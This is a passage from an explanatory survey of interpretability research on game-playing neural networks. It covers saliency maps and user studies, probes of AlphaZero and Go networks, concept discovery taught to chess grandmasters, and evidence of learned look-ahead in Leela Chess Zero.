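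The last row shows that the labels were incomplete. An agent fully blind to buzzsaws should fail about 32% of levels, as the original agent did when it could not see them. Removing the pattern raised the failure rate by only about 39% as much. Repeating the procedure brought the blindness to around 50% before other abilities suffered, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

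Attribution is also hard to interpret when objects usually appear together. In CoinRun, the coin and a long wall both appear at the end of the level. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both methods give the same value in every training level, but the second would make the wall look like a bad sign. A positive attribution for the coin is therefore not enough to predict what the agent will do when the coin is somewhere else.

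### Do varied levels make a network easier to read?

CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects from level to level, and the team found readable features mainly in the third convolutional layer, whose features correspond to objects. This match led them to the *diversity hypothesis*, that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training examples vary enough at that level. A network can memorise a few levels without a general coin detector, but when trained on enough different levels, it does better by recognising coins wherever they are.

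To test this, the researchers varied the number of training levels and trained two networks for each number. Two of the researchers then judged whether eight features in each network consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value in a sensible way. The table shows averages across both networks and both judges.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable |
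|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed over 99% of their training levels, so the training score did not distinguish memorising from general skill. Networks with more readable features mostly did better on unseen levels. With 100 training levels, the value estimate rose smoothly, as if the network had memorised the time remaining, and the features highlighted irrelevant background objects.

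The judgements were rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The judges did not know how many levels each network had trained on but could sometimes guess, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. The team calls its hypothesis "highly unproven". If true, it would help explain why the Breakout map depended on the tunnel's location. Breakout always starts with the same wall, so a network has little need to learn about tunnels in general.

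### Do the explanations help people?

A map can accurately reflect the network and still mislead the person looking at it. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on the planted coloured dots, and asked which had the more robust strategy. After watching the plain videos, 35% chose the agent that didn't rely on the dots, and after seeing the maps, 58% did. All the students saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice for comparison, so the maps may not account for the whole change. But students generally said they had switched because the other agent depended on the dots.

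In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps of whole objects help people predict an agent's next move. They made the maps by painting over one object at a time and measuring how the value of a move changed. If moving right is worth 5 with a ghost on the screen and 7 without it, the ghost scores −2. Forty people watched clips of a Ms. Pac-Man agent and predicted what it would do next. Half then saw three of these maps, and the other half saw the matching screenshots. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

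The maps did help in some situations. In one clip, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, as a person probably would. The agent instead went down for the dots, as 60% of the map group had predicted. The maps may be most useful when an agent's priorities differ from a person's, but they seem to have made participants somewhat less accurate elsewhere.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 people without AI training on a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars that split the expected reward into types such as damage to enemies, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, participants who saw bars did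 better than those who did not (p = 0.012), but the evidence that maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086). More explanation did not reliably help participants predict the agent's decisions. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate, apparently because the simple guess was right and the extra information confused people.

Studies of image classifiers have had similar results. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that the maps helped people notice some features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

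An alternative to a heat map is a slightly different screen on which the agent would have acted differently. Suppose Pac-Man takes a detour to a pill. If he would take the direct route with the ghost removed, he was probably avoiding the ghost rather than failing to find the shortest path. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained a network to generate such screens, and participants in their user study identified agents' strategies better with it than with an earlier method. If a generated screen is unrealistic, it may show only how the agent responds to a strange picture.

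The most direct recent test, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), gave less encouraging results. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each rewarded for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or dying quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify which of the four goals an agent had, based on a single game situation and an explanation. Each person answered four such questions for each type of explanation.

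| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Statement of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing at random | 25% |

With the maps, participants identified the agents' goals no better than by guessing, and for every goal the most common answer was wrong. The test was a difficult one for this method because SARFA explains an agent's next action, while the question was about its long-term goal. Some participants also found the explanations or the task confusing, and the agents did not always play well. Still, someone looking for a fault in an agent often needs to know what it is trying to achieve.

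In the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants said they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but 24% of those 188 answers were correct. Asking people whether an explanation helped them would have missed this problem. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that studies should measure what people can do with an explanation as well as what they think of it.

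## Which human concepts do the networks contain, and can people learn new ones from them?

The CoinRun team found patterns in a network's activations and then named them. Researchers can also start with a concept that players already use, such as the bishop pair in chess, and train a small model, called a *probe*, to detect it in the activations. AlphaZero is an interesting subject because it never saw a human game, so any human concept in its network must have come from playing chess.

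### How a probe works

A chess player has the bishop pair while both of that player's bishops, one on light squares and one on dark squares, are still on the board. A program can check this in any position, so researchers can label as many examples as they need. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested for concepts like this one in four steps:

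1. They collected positions from 100,000 human games, and a program labelled each position 1 if it contained the concept and 0 if it did not. They used equal numbers of both.
2. They ran AlphaZero's network on every position, without search, and recorded the 16,384 activations at the end of one layer.
3. They trained a probe to predict the label from these activations, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
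4. They measured how often the probe was right on new positions.

They repeated this for 20 layers and for many versions of the network saved during training, to find out when each concept appeared and in which layers.

Like a unit in TD-Gammon's network, the probe squashes a weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1:

probability = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Here the z's are activations, the w's are the probe's weights, b is a constant and σ is the squashing function. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero, so the probe relies on a small part of the layer. The researchers deliberately kept the probe weak because a larger model could work out a concept from the piece positions by itself, and its success would not show what AlphaZero's network had computed.

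For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, which turns an accuracy of 90% into 0.8. For concepts with a range of values, such as how freely the pieces can move, they used r², which measures how much better the probe does than always guessing the average. If the probe's squared errors add up to a quarter of those from guessing the average, r² is 0.75.

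A probe can predict some concepts from the encoded board alone, and even a network with random weights mixes its inputs in ways that may help a probe. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input and on the untrained network. A probe's score is evidence of something AlphaZero learned only if it is higher than both of these baselines.

### What AlphaZero's network contains

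McGrath and colleagues probed the network for the components of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and for 116 concepts that they programmed themselves. They could read many of these from the network, including some complicated ones. In the longer version of the paper, released in 2021, a probe for Stockfish's complete evaluation reached an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. It did so in every version of the network from step 64,000 of the one million training steps onwards.

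Many concepts stayed hard to read from the network until about 32,000 training steps, and then improved quickly. In the trained network, scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off, but the score for a threat of checkmate on the next move kept rising through the whole network. Some of this improvement across layers is unavoidable, because each convolutional layer combines information only from nearby squares, so it takes several layers to connect a bishop with a queen on the far side of the board.

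In well-trained networks, probes could detect other concepts, Stockfish's assessments of threats and of the balance of pieces, much better in early layers than in late ones. A researcher who examined only the last layer would therefore have missed this information. The later layers may have used it and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that cannot be recovered with a weighted sum.

Probes did badly on a few concepts, most of which involved pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The probes may be at fault, because a side can have up to eight pawns and the penalty on weights discourages a probe from combining information about many squares. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

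A probe's mistakes can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest from Stockfish's actual score. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position much more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore an imminent capture because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The probe's errors apparently reflect this difference between the two programs.

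Concepts also became harder to detect in the later layers of a chess network that did not learn through self-play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with 70% to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% by layer 15. They call the later layers "alien", which goes further than the evidence, since the information may still be there in a form that the probes could not detect.

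Lomasov and colleagues also used positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in random places. For probes trained on standard chess, accuracy for knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away) fell from 84% on standard positions to 72% on Chess960. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but accuracy may have fallen because the probes were trained only on standard positions. Probes trained on Chess960 alone did no better for this concept, but the researchers had only 240 such positions for six concepts.

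### Does the network use what a probe finds?

The main objection to probing is that a probe can find information that has no effect on the network's output. It may also detect something that often occurs with the concept instead of the concept itself. Suppose players with the bishop pair usually have more open diagonals. A probe trained to find the bishop pair might detect the open diagonals instead and still do well on new positions from similar games.

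The direct test of whether a network uses a concept is a causal intervention, such as the CoinRun team's removal of the buzzsaw pattern. McGrath and colleagues did not attempt one, and they explain why it is difficult in chess. If a queen is shielding its king from an attack, researchers cannot move the queen to safety without putting the king in check, so they cannot change one concept without changing another. They could edit the activations instead, but this might produce combinations of activations that never occur in real positions and lead the later layers to compute nonsense.

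They looked instead for links between the concepts and the network's value estimate. In one test, they fitted a formula that predicted this estimate from the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Early in training the formula's weights made little sense, but after 128,000 steps they were close to the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. In another test, they used broader concepts from Stockfish. The number and value of the pieces mattered from about 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only at around 32,000 steps, about when probes began to read many concepts well. These links are still correlations, but they connect the concepts to one of the network's outputs.

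AlphaZero's openings changed at about the same time. For the first 25,000 training steps, the network gave all 20 possible first moves similar probabilities. It then quickly began to favour advancing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares, the most popular first moves among people. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four especially popular replies to the king's pawn advance rose from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had to learn what the pieces are worth and why mobility matters before it could recognise good openings. The order fits this explanation, but they did not test it by removing those concepts.

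Human players' first moves became more varied over time, while AlphaZero's became less varied as it trained. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety in bits, where an even choice among 20 moves is 4.32 bits. AlphaZero's variety fell from 4.32 bits to 2.86, about the same as an even choice among seven moves. In recorded human games, it rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is uneven because the old records come from relatively strong players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

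AlphaZero's development also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening where White brings out a bishop on the third move, Black's two main replies are to attack the bishop with a pawn or to bring out a knight. Modern players consider them about equally good. In two of four training runs, AlphaZero gave the pawn move a probability of more than 85%, and in the other two it gave the knight move about 90%. AlphaZero may therefore learn human concepts reliably without developing the same style of play every time.

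Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the researchers, examined games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. The version from 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, and Kramnik thought the main difference was that it valued the pieces more accurately. He thought the version from 64,000 steps was better at king safety, and the one from 128,000 was better at judging which attacks would succeed. His order matches the one from the value estimates, which makes it less likely that the probes merely found irrelevant patterns.

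### Tests of behaviour in Hex

Researchers can test more cleanly in Hex whether an agent uses a concept. Two players take turns filling cells on a hexagonal grid, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A basic pattern is the *bridge*, in which a player can connect two pieces by filling either of two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other.

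Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested an AlphaZero-style agent on nine such patterns, using probes and tests of play. As a baseline for the probes, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but the pieces no longer form a bridge. If a probe identified bridges with 95% accuracy on real boards and 70% on shuffled ones, its score would be 25 percentage points.

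To test the agent's play, the researchers built 100 positions for each pattern. In the bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two empty cells, and the agent loses unless it fills the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the patterns that help a player connect pieces. It did worse with *dead cells*, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. It still filled a useless cell in about a quarter of these tests, and the probes also worked less well for these concepts. Training does little to discourage such moves when the agent will win or lose anyway.

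The agent began to pass the tests before the probes began to improve. Lovering and colleagues think the tree search found the right moves first, and the network learned the patterns as it learned to copy the search.

The two kinds of evidence are stronger together than either is alone, but Lovering and colleagues did not test whether the agent misplays a bridge when its network fails to represent that bridge. An agent could also pass many of the tests by following a simpler rule, such as blocking any chain that is about to win. The agent's results differed somewhat between patterns, which suggests that this rule does not fully explain them.

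### Concepts from players' comments

A program can recognise a bridge in Hex, but many Go concepts, such as *sente* (roughly, having the initiative), have no exact definition. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) therefore took their labels from comments that volunteers had written while reviewing other people's games. Using about 458,000 comments from 9,524 games, they trained probes to predict from a position whether its comment contained a particular Go term.

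They studied ELF OpenGo, which learned through self-play, and a network trained to imitate human moves. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random position whose comment does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
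| Ko | Repeated capture of single stones | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Go terms were easier to predict than ordinary words, and the trained imitation network gave better results than an untrained copy. The low scores do not necessarily mean that the networks lack a concept, because reviewers often leave out obvious things and mention moves that nobody played. When Tomlin and colleagues used simple rules to label walls, cuts, eyes and ladders on the board itself, the average score was 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for the self-play network.

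The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across words. This might mean that self-play and human games teach networks similar concepts, or only that some words are easier to predict from any Go position. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues did not test whether the networks use any of the concepts, and they describe probing as a method that finds correlations.

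Probes also work on agents that see only a screen. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) studied DeepMind's agent for a capture-the-flag version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. They tried to read the answers to about 200 yes-or-no questions from its activations, such as whether it was carrying the flag and whether it had recently seen a teammate. They could read many of the answers, and some single units responded to important events, such as an opponent taking the team's flag. However, the agent's actions may not depend on those units.

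### Looking for patterns without names

All these probes depend on a list of concepts people already have. McGrath and colleagues also split AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns without using labels, as the CoinRun team had done, but they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, looked for combinations of stones that affect KataGo's value estimate. For two stones, A and B, they calculated

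interaction = v(A and B) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)

where v is White's advantage according to the network. Suppose it is 0 without either stone, 0.2 with A, 0.1 with B and 0.8 with both. The interaction is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.5, so most of the benefit comes from having both stones. Larger groups need many more terms, so the researchers analysed only ten stones at a time, which already gives 1,024 possible combinations. They found that 80% to 85% of the interactions were negligible.

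Professional players compared the important combinations with their own understanding of Go. Many matched it, but a few conflicted with it. Those few might reveal something people have missed, or they might be mistakes by KataGo, whose network badly misjudges rings of stones.

### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt to learn from one of these networks. They wanted to find ideas that were new to chess players, just as move 37 seemed new to Go players, and teach them to some of the world's best chess players.

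The researchers began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This focused their search for concepts on those that AlphaZero learned late in training. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's tree search chose with lines it rejected. If AlphaZero chose a line because of some concept, the activations along that line should contain more of the concept than those along the rejected lines.

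Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in activation space, which is a list of weights v like those in a probe. They looked for a direction with as few non-zero weights as possible that satisfies

v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at every step of the lines. The dot means multiplying each weight by its activation and adding the products. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which are (3, 1) after a move in the chosen line and (1, 2) after a move in the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) gives scores of 3 and 1, so it fits. The direction (0, 1) gives 1 and 2, so it does not. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

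In an earlier version of the paper, released in 2023, Schut and colleagues tested this method on concepts with known labels. In one late layer, the inequalities held in 99% of new examples for concepts about which pieces were on the board, but in only 76% for Stockfish's concepts. When they shifted the activations further in a known concept's direction, AlphaZero's moves became more typical of that concept. This is a causal intervention, so it is better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the network can use such directions.

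The method produced many directions, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues discarded most of them in two stages.

They first checked whether another network could learn the concept. For each direction, they collected *prototypes*, positions in which the direction separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained this "student" on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the directions.

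They then checked whether each concept was new. They ran the network on 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, and tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first stage, so about 175 of every 10,000 original directions would pass both stages.

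The filter is a rough measure of novelty, because a grandmaster may already know some of the ideas that AlphaZero's games represent better than human games do. In one layer that Schut and colleagues used, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent directions and human games 7,857. They take this as evidence that AlphaZero has concepts that people lack. But the network had trained on AlphaZero's own games, which may partly explain why it represents them in more detail.

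The surviving concepts are hard to name, as one example shows. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved White's bishop to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats to the same square. This apparently pointless detour helps White because the pawn move weakens the black king. In one later line, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better, but would be losing without that weakness.

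Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but using them together in this position seems new. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero quietly moves its queen and prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the two plans have in common. They found that the concept's direction is related to those for controlling space and recapturing pieces, but this does not define the concept.

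### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught through examples, so they did not need a definition. Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each studied three or four concepts, 13 in total. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of the lines from its search. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

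| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6%, but the counts show an improvement of 9 percentage points. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

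All four players improved, but the samples are small. One more correct answer raises a player's score by about 8 percentage points, so the fourth player gained roughly one puzzle. If the score on each of the ten concepts that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about one time in 18.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. Scores changed by whole puzzles, with eight increases, three ties and two decreases, so the standard error should be at least about 0.32, and the gain would be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The result is still encouraging, but much less certain than the published standard error implies.

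A larger problem is the lack of a control group. After seeing a dozen puzzles with strange, quiet solutions, the grandmasters could have improved just by looking for such moves, without learning any of the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players, who routinely look for unusual ideas. They assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with about four per concept in each test, one set could easily have been harder than the other.

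In the experiment with student networks, some students studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, which provided a comparison that the human experiment lacked. A similar test for people would show half of the players AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles about one concept, show the other half its solutions to unrelated puzzles, and then give everyone the same final test. If the players who had studied the concept did better, general practice could not explain the difference. Few people play at this level, but each grandmaster could study some concepts and serve as a control for others.

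The players' comments provide some further evidence. They called some ideas "something new" and "not natural", and one player explained in detail how AlphaZero's queen move prepared the pawn sacrifice. That player understood at least the purpose of the move. The experiment did not test whether the explanation matches what AlphaZero's network computed.

### Did Go professionals learn reasons or moves?

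Go offers a much larger sample, because professionals have studied AI programs since AlphaGo. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and these moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

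This is good evidence that professional play changed, and the timing makes Go programs the most likely cause. But the study had no comparison group either, since nearly all professionals had access to the same ideas. It also used a Go program to judge the moves, so a player who memorised an opening that Go programs rate highly would score better without understanding it. Backgammon players could similarly copy TD-Gammon's opening moves without knowing the reasons for them.

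Memorising moves helps most in the opening, where the same positions recur, and less in the middle game, where players soon reach positions they have never studied. Shin Jin-seo's first win against KataGo in 2026 depended on a middle-game fight, so he must have learned more than a list of moves. But he had also spent his career learning from human teachers and opponents, so the win cannot show how much of his understanding came from AI.

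A better test would be to show professionals pairs of Go positions in which an opening move popular with AI programs is right in one and wrong in the other. The two positions could differ only in a single stone on the far side of the board, which can decide whether a ladder works. Players who had learned only the move would play it in both positions, while those who had learned the reason for it would look for the stone.

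## Does a chess network look ahead before any search is run?

A Go player has to look ahead to tell whether a ladder works. In an AlphaZero-style program, the tree search does this. But the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, often finds combinations (forced sequences that usually involve a sacrifice) without search. It processes the position once and gives each legal move a probability. A bot that chose its moves this way reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best players.

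The network might have learned a huge stock of patterns. It would then give a knight sacrifice next to a cramped king a high probability because similar sacrifices worked in training. Or it might use *look-ahead*, computing something about later moves and using the result to choose the first one. Both methods could produce the same move, so researchers have to examine the network's activations to tell them apart.

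### Looking for a move on its square

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a version of Leela's network, a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, 24 *attention heads* pass information between squares. Every head has 4,096 links, one from each square to each square, and the network computes how much information each link carries for each position. At the end, it scores each move using only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

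In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6, and Black has to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. They count each side's turn separately, so the rook move is the third move. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect the probability of the knight move, even though the rook is still on d4.

### Three tests

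*Activation patching* measures how much one part of a network matters for one output:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, so that this move is no longer good. Run the network on the altered board and save its activations.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
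4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

Jenner and colleagues chose changes that greatly affected Leela's output but hardly affected that of a much weaker network with 390,000 weights. This should keep changes that matter only because of what happens two moves later and exclude those that any simple rule would detect.

They measured the effects in *log odds*:

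log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

If the correct move's probability p falls from 0.8 to 0.3, its log odds fall from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, a drop of about 2.2. The same drop would take a probability of 0.5 to about 0.1. Log odds are useful here because probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly move even when the underlying scores change a lot.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. In the knight puzzle, the altered square mattered most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. In puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, the reply's square did not stand out in the same way. Jenner and colleagues don't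 know why, but suggest that the reply may have been too obvious to need much computation.

If information about the rook move influences the knight move, it has to travel from h4 to g6. To find the route, the researchers used *ablation*, setting parts of the network to zero. One head in layer 12 often had a strong link between the landing squares of the third and first moves. Zeroing only that link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while zeroing the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect. That is a large effect for one of about 1.5 million links, but in most puzzles the network depended on it much less.

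Other heads have links that follow the moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the knight puzzle, they would cut the links that carry information out of h4 in the rook heads, except the one to d4. The network could still represent the rook move but would get less information about what the rook would attack from h4. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, such cuts lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Cutting links in the heads for other pieces, or links from a random square, made little difference.

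In the third test, a probe predicted the third move from the network's activations. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. The patching and ablation results are evidence that the network also uses this information.

### What the choice of puzzles leaves out

Of 900,000 puzzles collected from Lichess, about 22,500 passed the filters. A puzzle passed only if the weak network gave every move by the solving side a probability of 10% or less and Leela's network gave each of those moves at least 50%. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one clear continuation to look for.

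These filters are sensible for finding look-ahead, but they make it impossible to tell how often the network uses it. Most chess positions have no forced win, and a player can handle many of them with general principles. Jenner and colleagues say they are not claiming that the network looks ahead in every position. In the first version of their paper, they called the findings an "existence proof", which describes the result well. In the final version, they call them "clear evidence" of learned look-ahead, which is also fair if it refers only to these puzzles.

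The filters also increase the share of sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved there. In the other 17% of the selected puzzles, nearly all the effects were weaker, and cutting the special link in layer 12 did less damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 links. The head may therefore be specialised for sacrifices.

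In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to longer sequences and reported that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The behaviour varied greatly from one position to another.

### Reading a move from every layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) found that the network often does not play the right continuation even when it has worked it out. They used the *logit lens*, a method from research on language models that shows which output a network would produce if it stopped at an earlier layer.

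To read layer 8, for example, the researchers ran the network normally up to that layer and replaced everything the later layers would add with zeros. They kept the rescaling steps built into those layers, because the final part of the network needs activations on a certain scale. The final part then turned the result into move probabilities. The method trains nothing new, so it has no tendency to reproduce the network's final answer.

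The final part of the network might not produce sensible moves from an early layer's activations, so Sandmann and colleagues tested how good the resulting moves were. They held a tournament between the layers, in which each played its most probable move, and also ran the layers as bots on Lichess. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Moves read after | Tournament Elo | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
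| Input, before any layer | 351 | 545 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 | 860 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 | 1,205 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 | 1,482 |
| Full network | 2,268 | 2,099 |

Playing strength rises quickly in the first layers, hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, and then rises steeply. The late layers can change the network's choice of move as well as its confidence in that choice. Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the moves is only weakly related to the final ranking. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the most probable move was a queen move at the input, a capture in the early layers, a check by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. Only the full network chose the winning knight sacrifice.

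### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

In other puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move the highest probability, but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They used Jenner and colleagues' filters, but selected for forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones, and found 8,648. The same filters gave 23,601 solved puzzles, roughly three for every forgotten one.

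Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution. The share of sacrifices is high partly because the filters favour them. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, which allows a fairer comparison, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. Nearly half of the 8,648 solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

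Because moves were read from so many layers, one layer could pick the right move by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played. This confirms that the network can find the rest of the combination, but not that it considered the combination before the first move. Better evidence against luck is that the solution was still the most probable move just before the final layer's last calculation in 63.4% of the puzzles.

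They also repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles:

- Patching the landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, although it was somewhat smaller than in the solved puzzles.
- Cutting the special link in layer 12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6%, this one link mattered more than the head's other 4,095 links together.
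- A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles.

The network therefore still represents the winning continuation in many of these positions, and this information raises the probability of the right move, though not enough for the network to choose it. The special link is only part of the explanation. In puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer, cutting the link removed that move from first place in 29.9% of cases. In the rest, other parts of the network were enough to keep it first.

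### Steering against safe play

The quiet moves suggested that the late layers favour safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as the safety of the player's own king. For each layer ℓ they computed

preference = Σ π_ℓ(m) × Δc(m)

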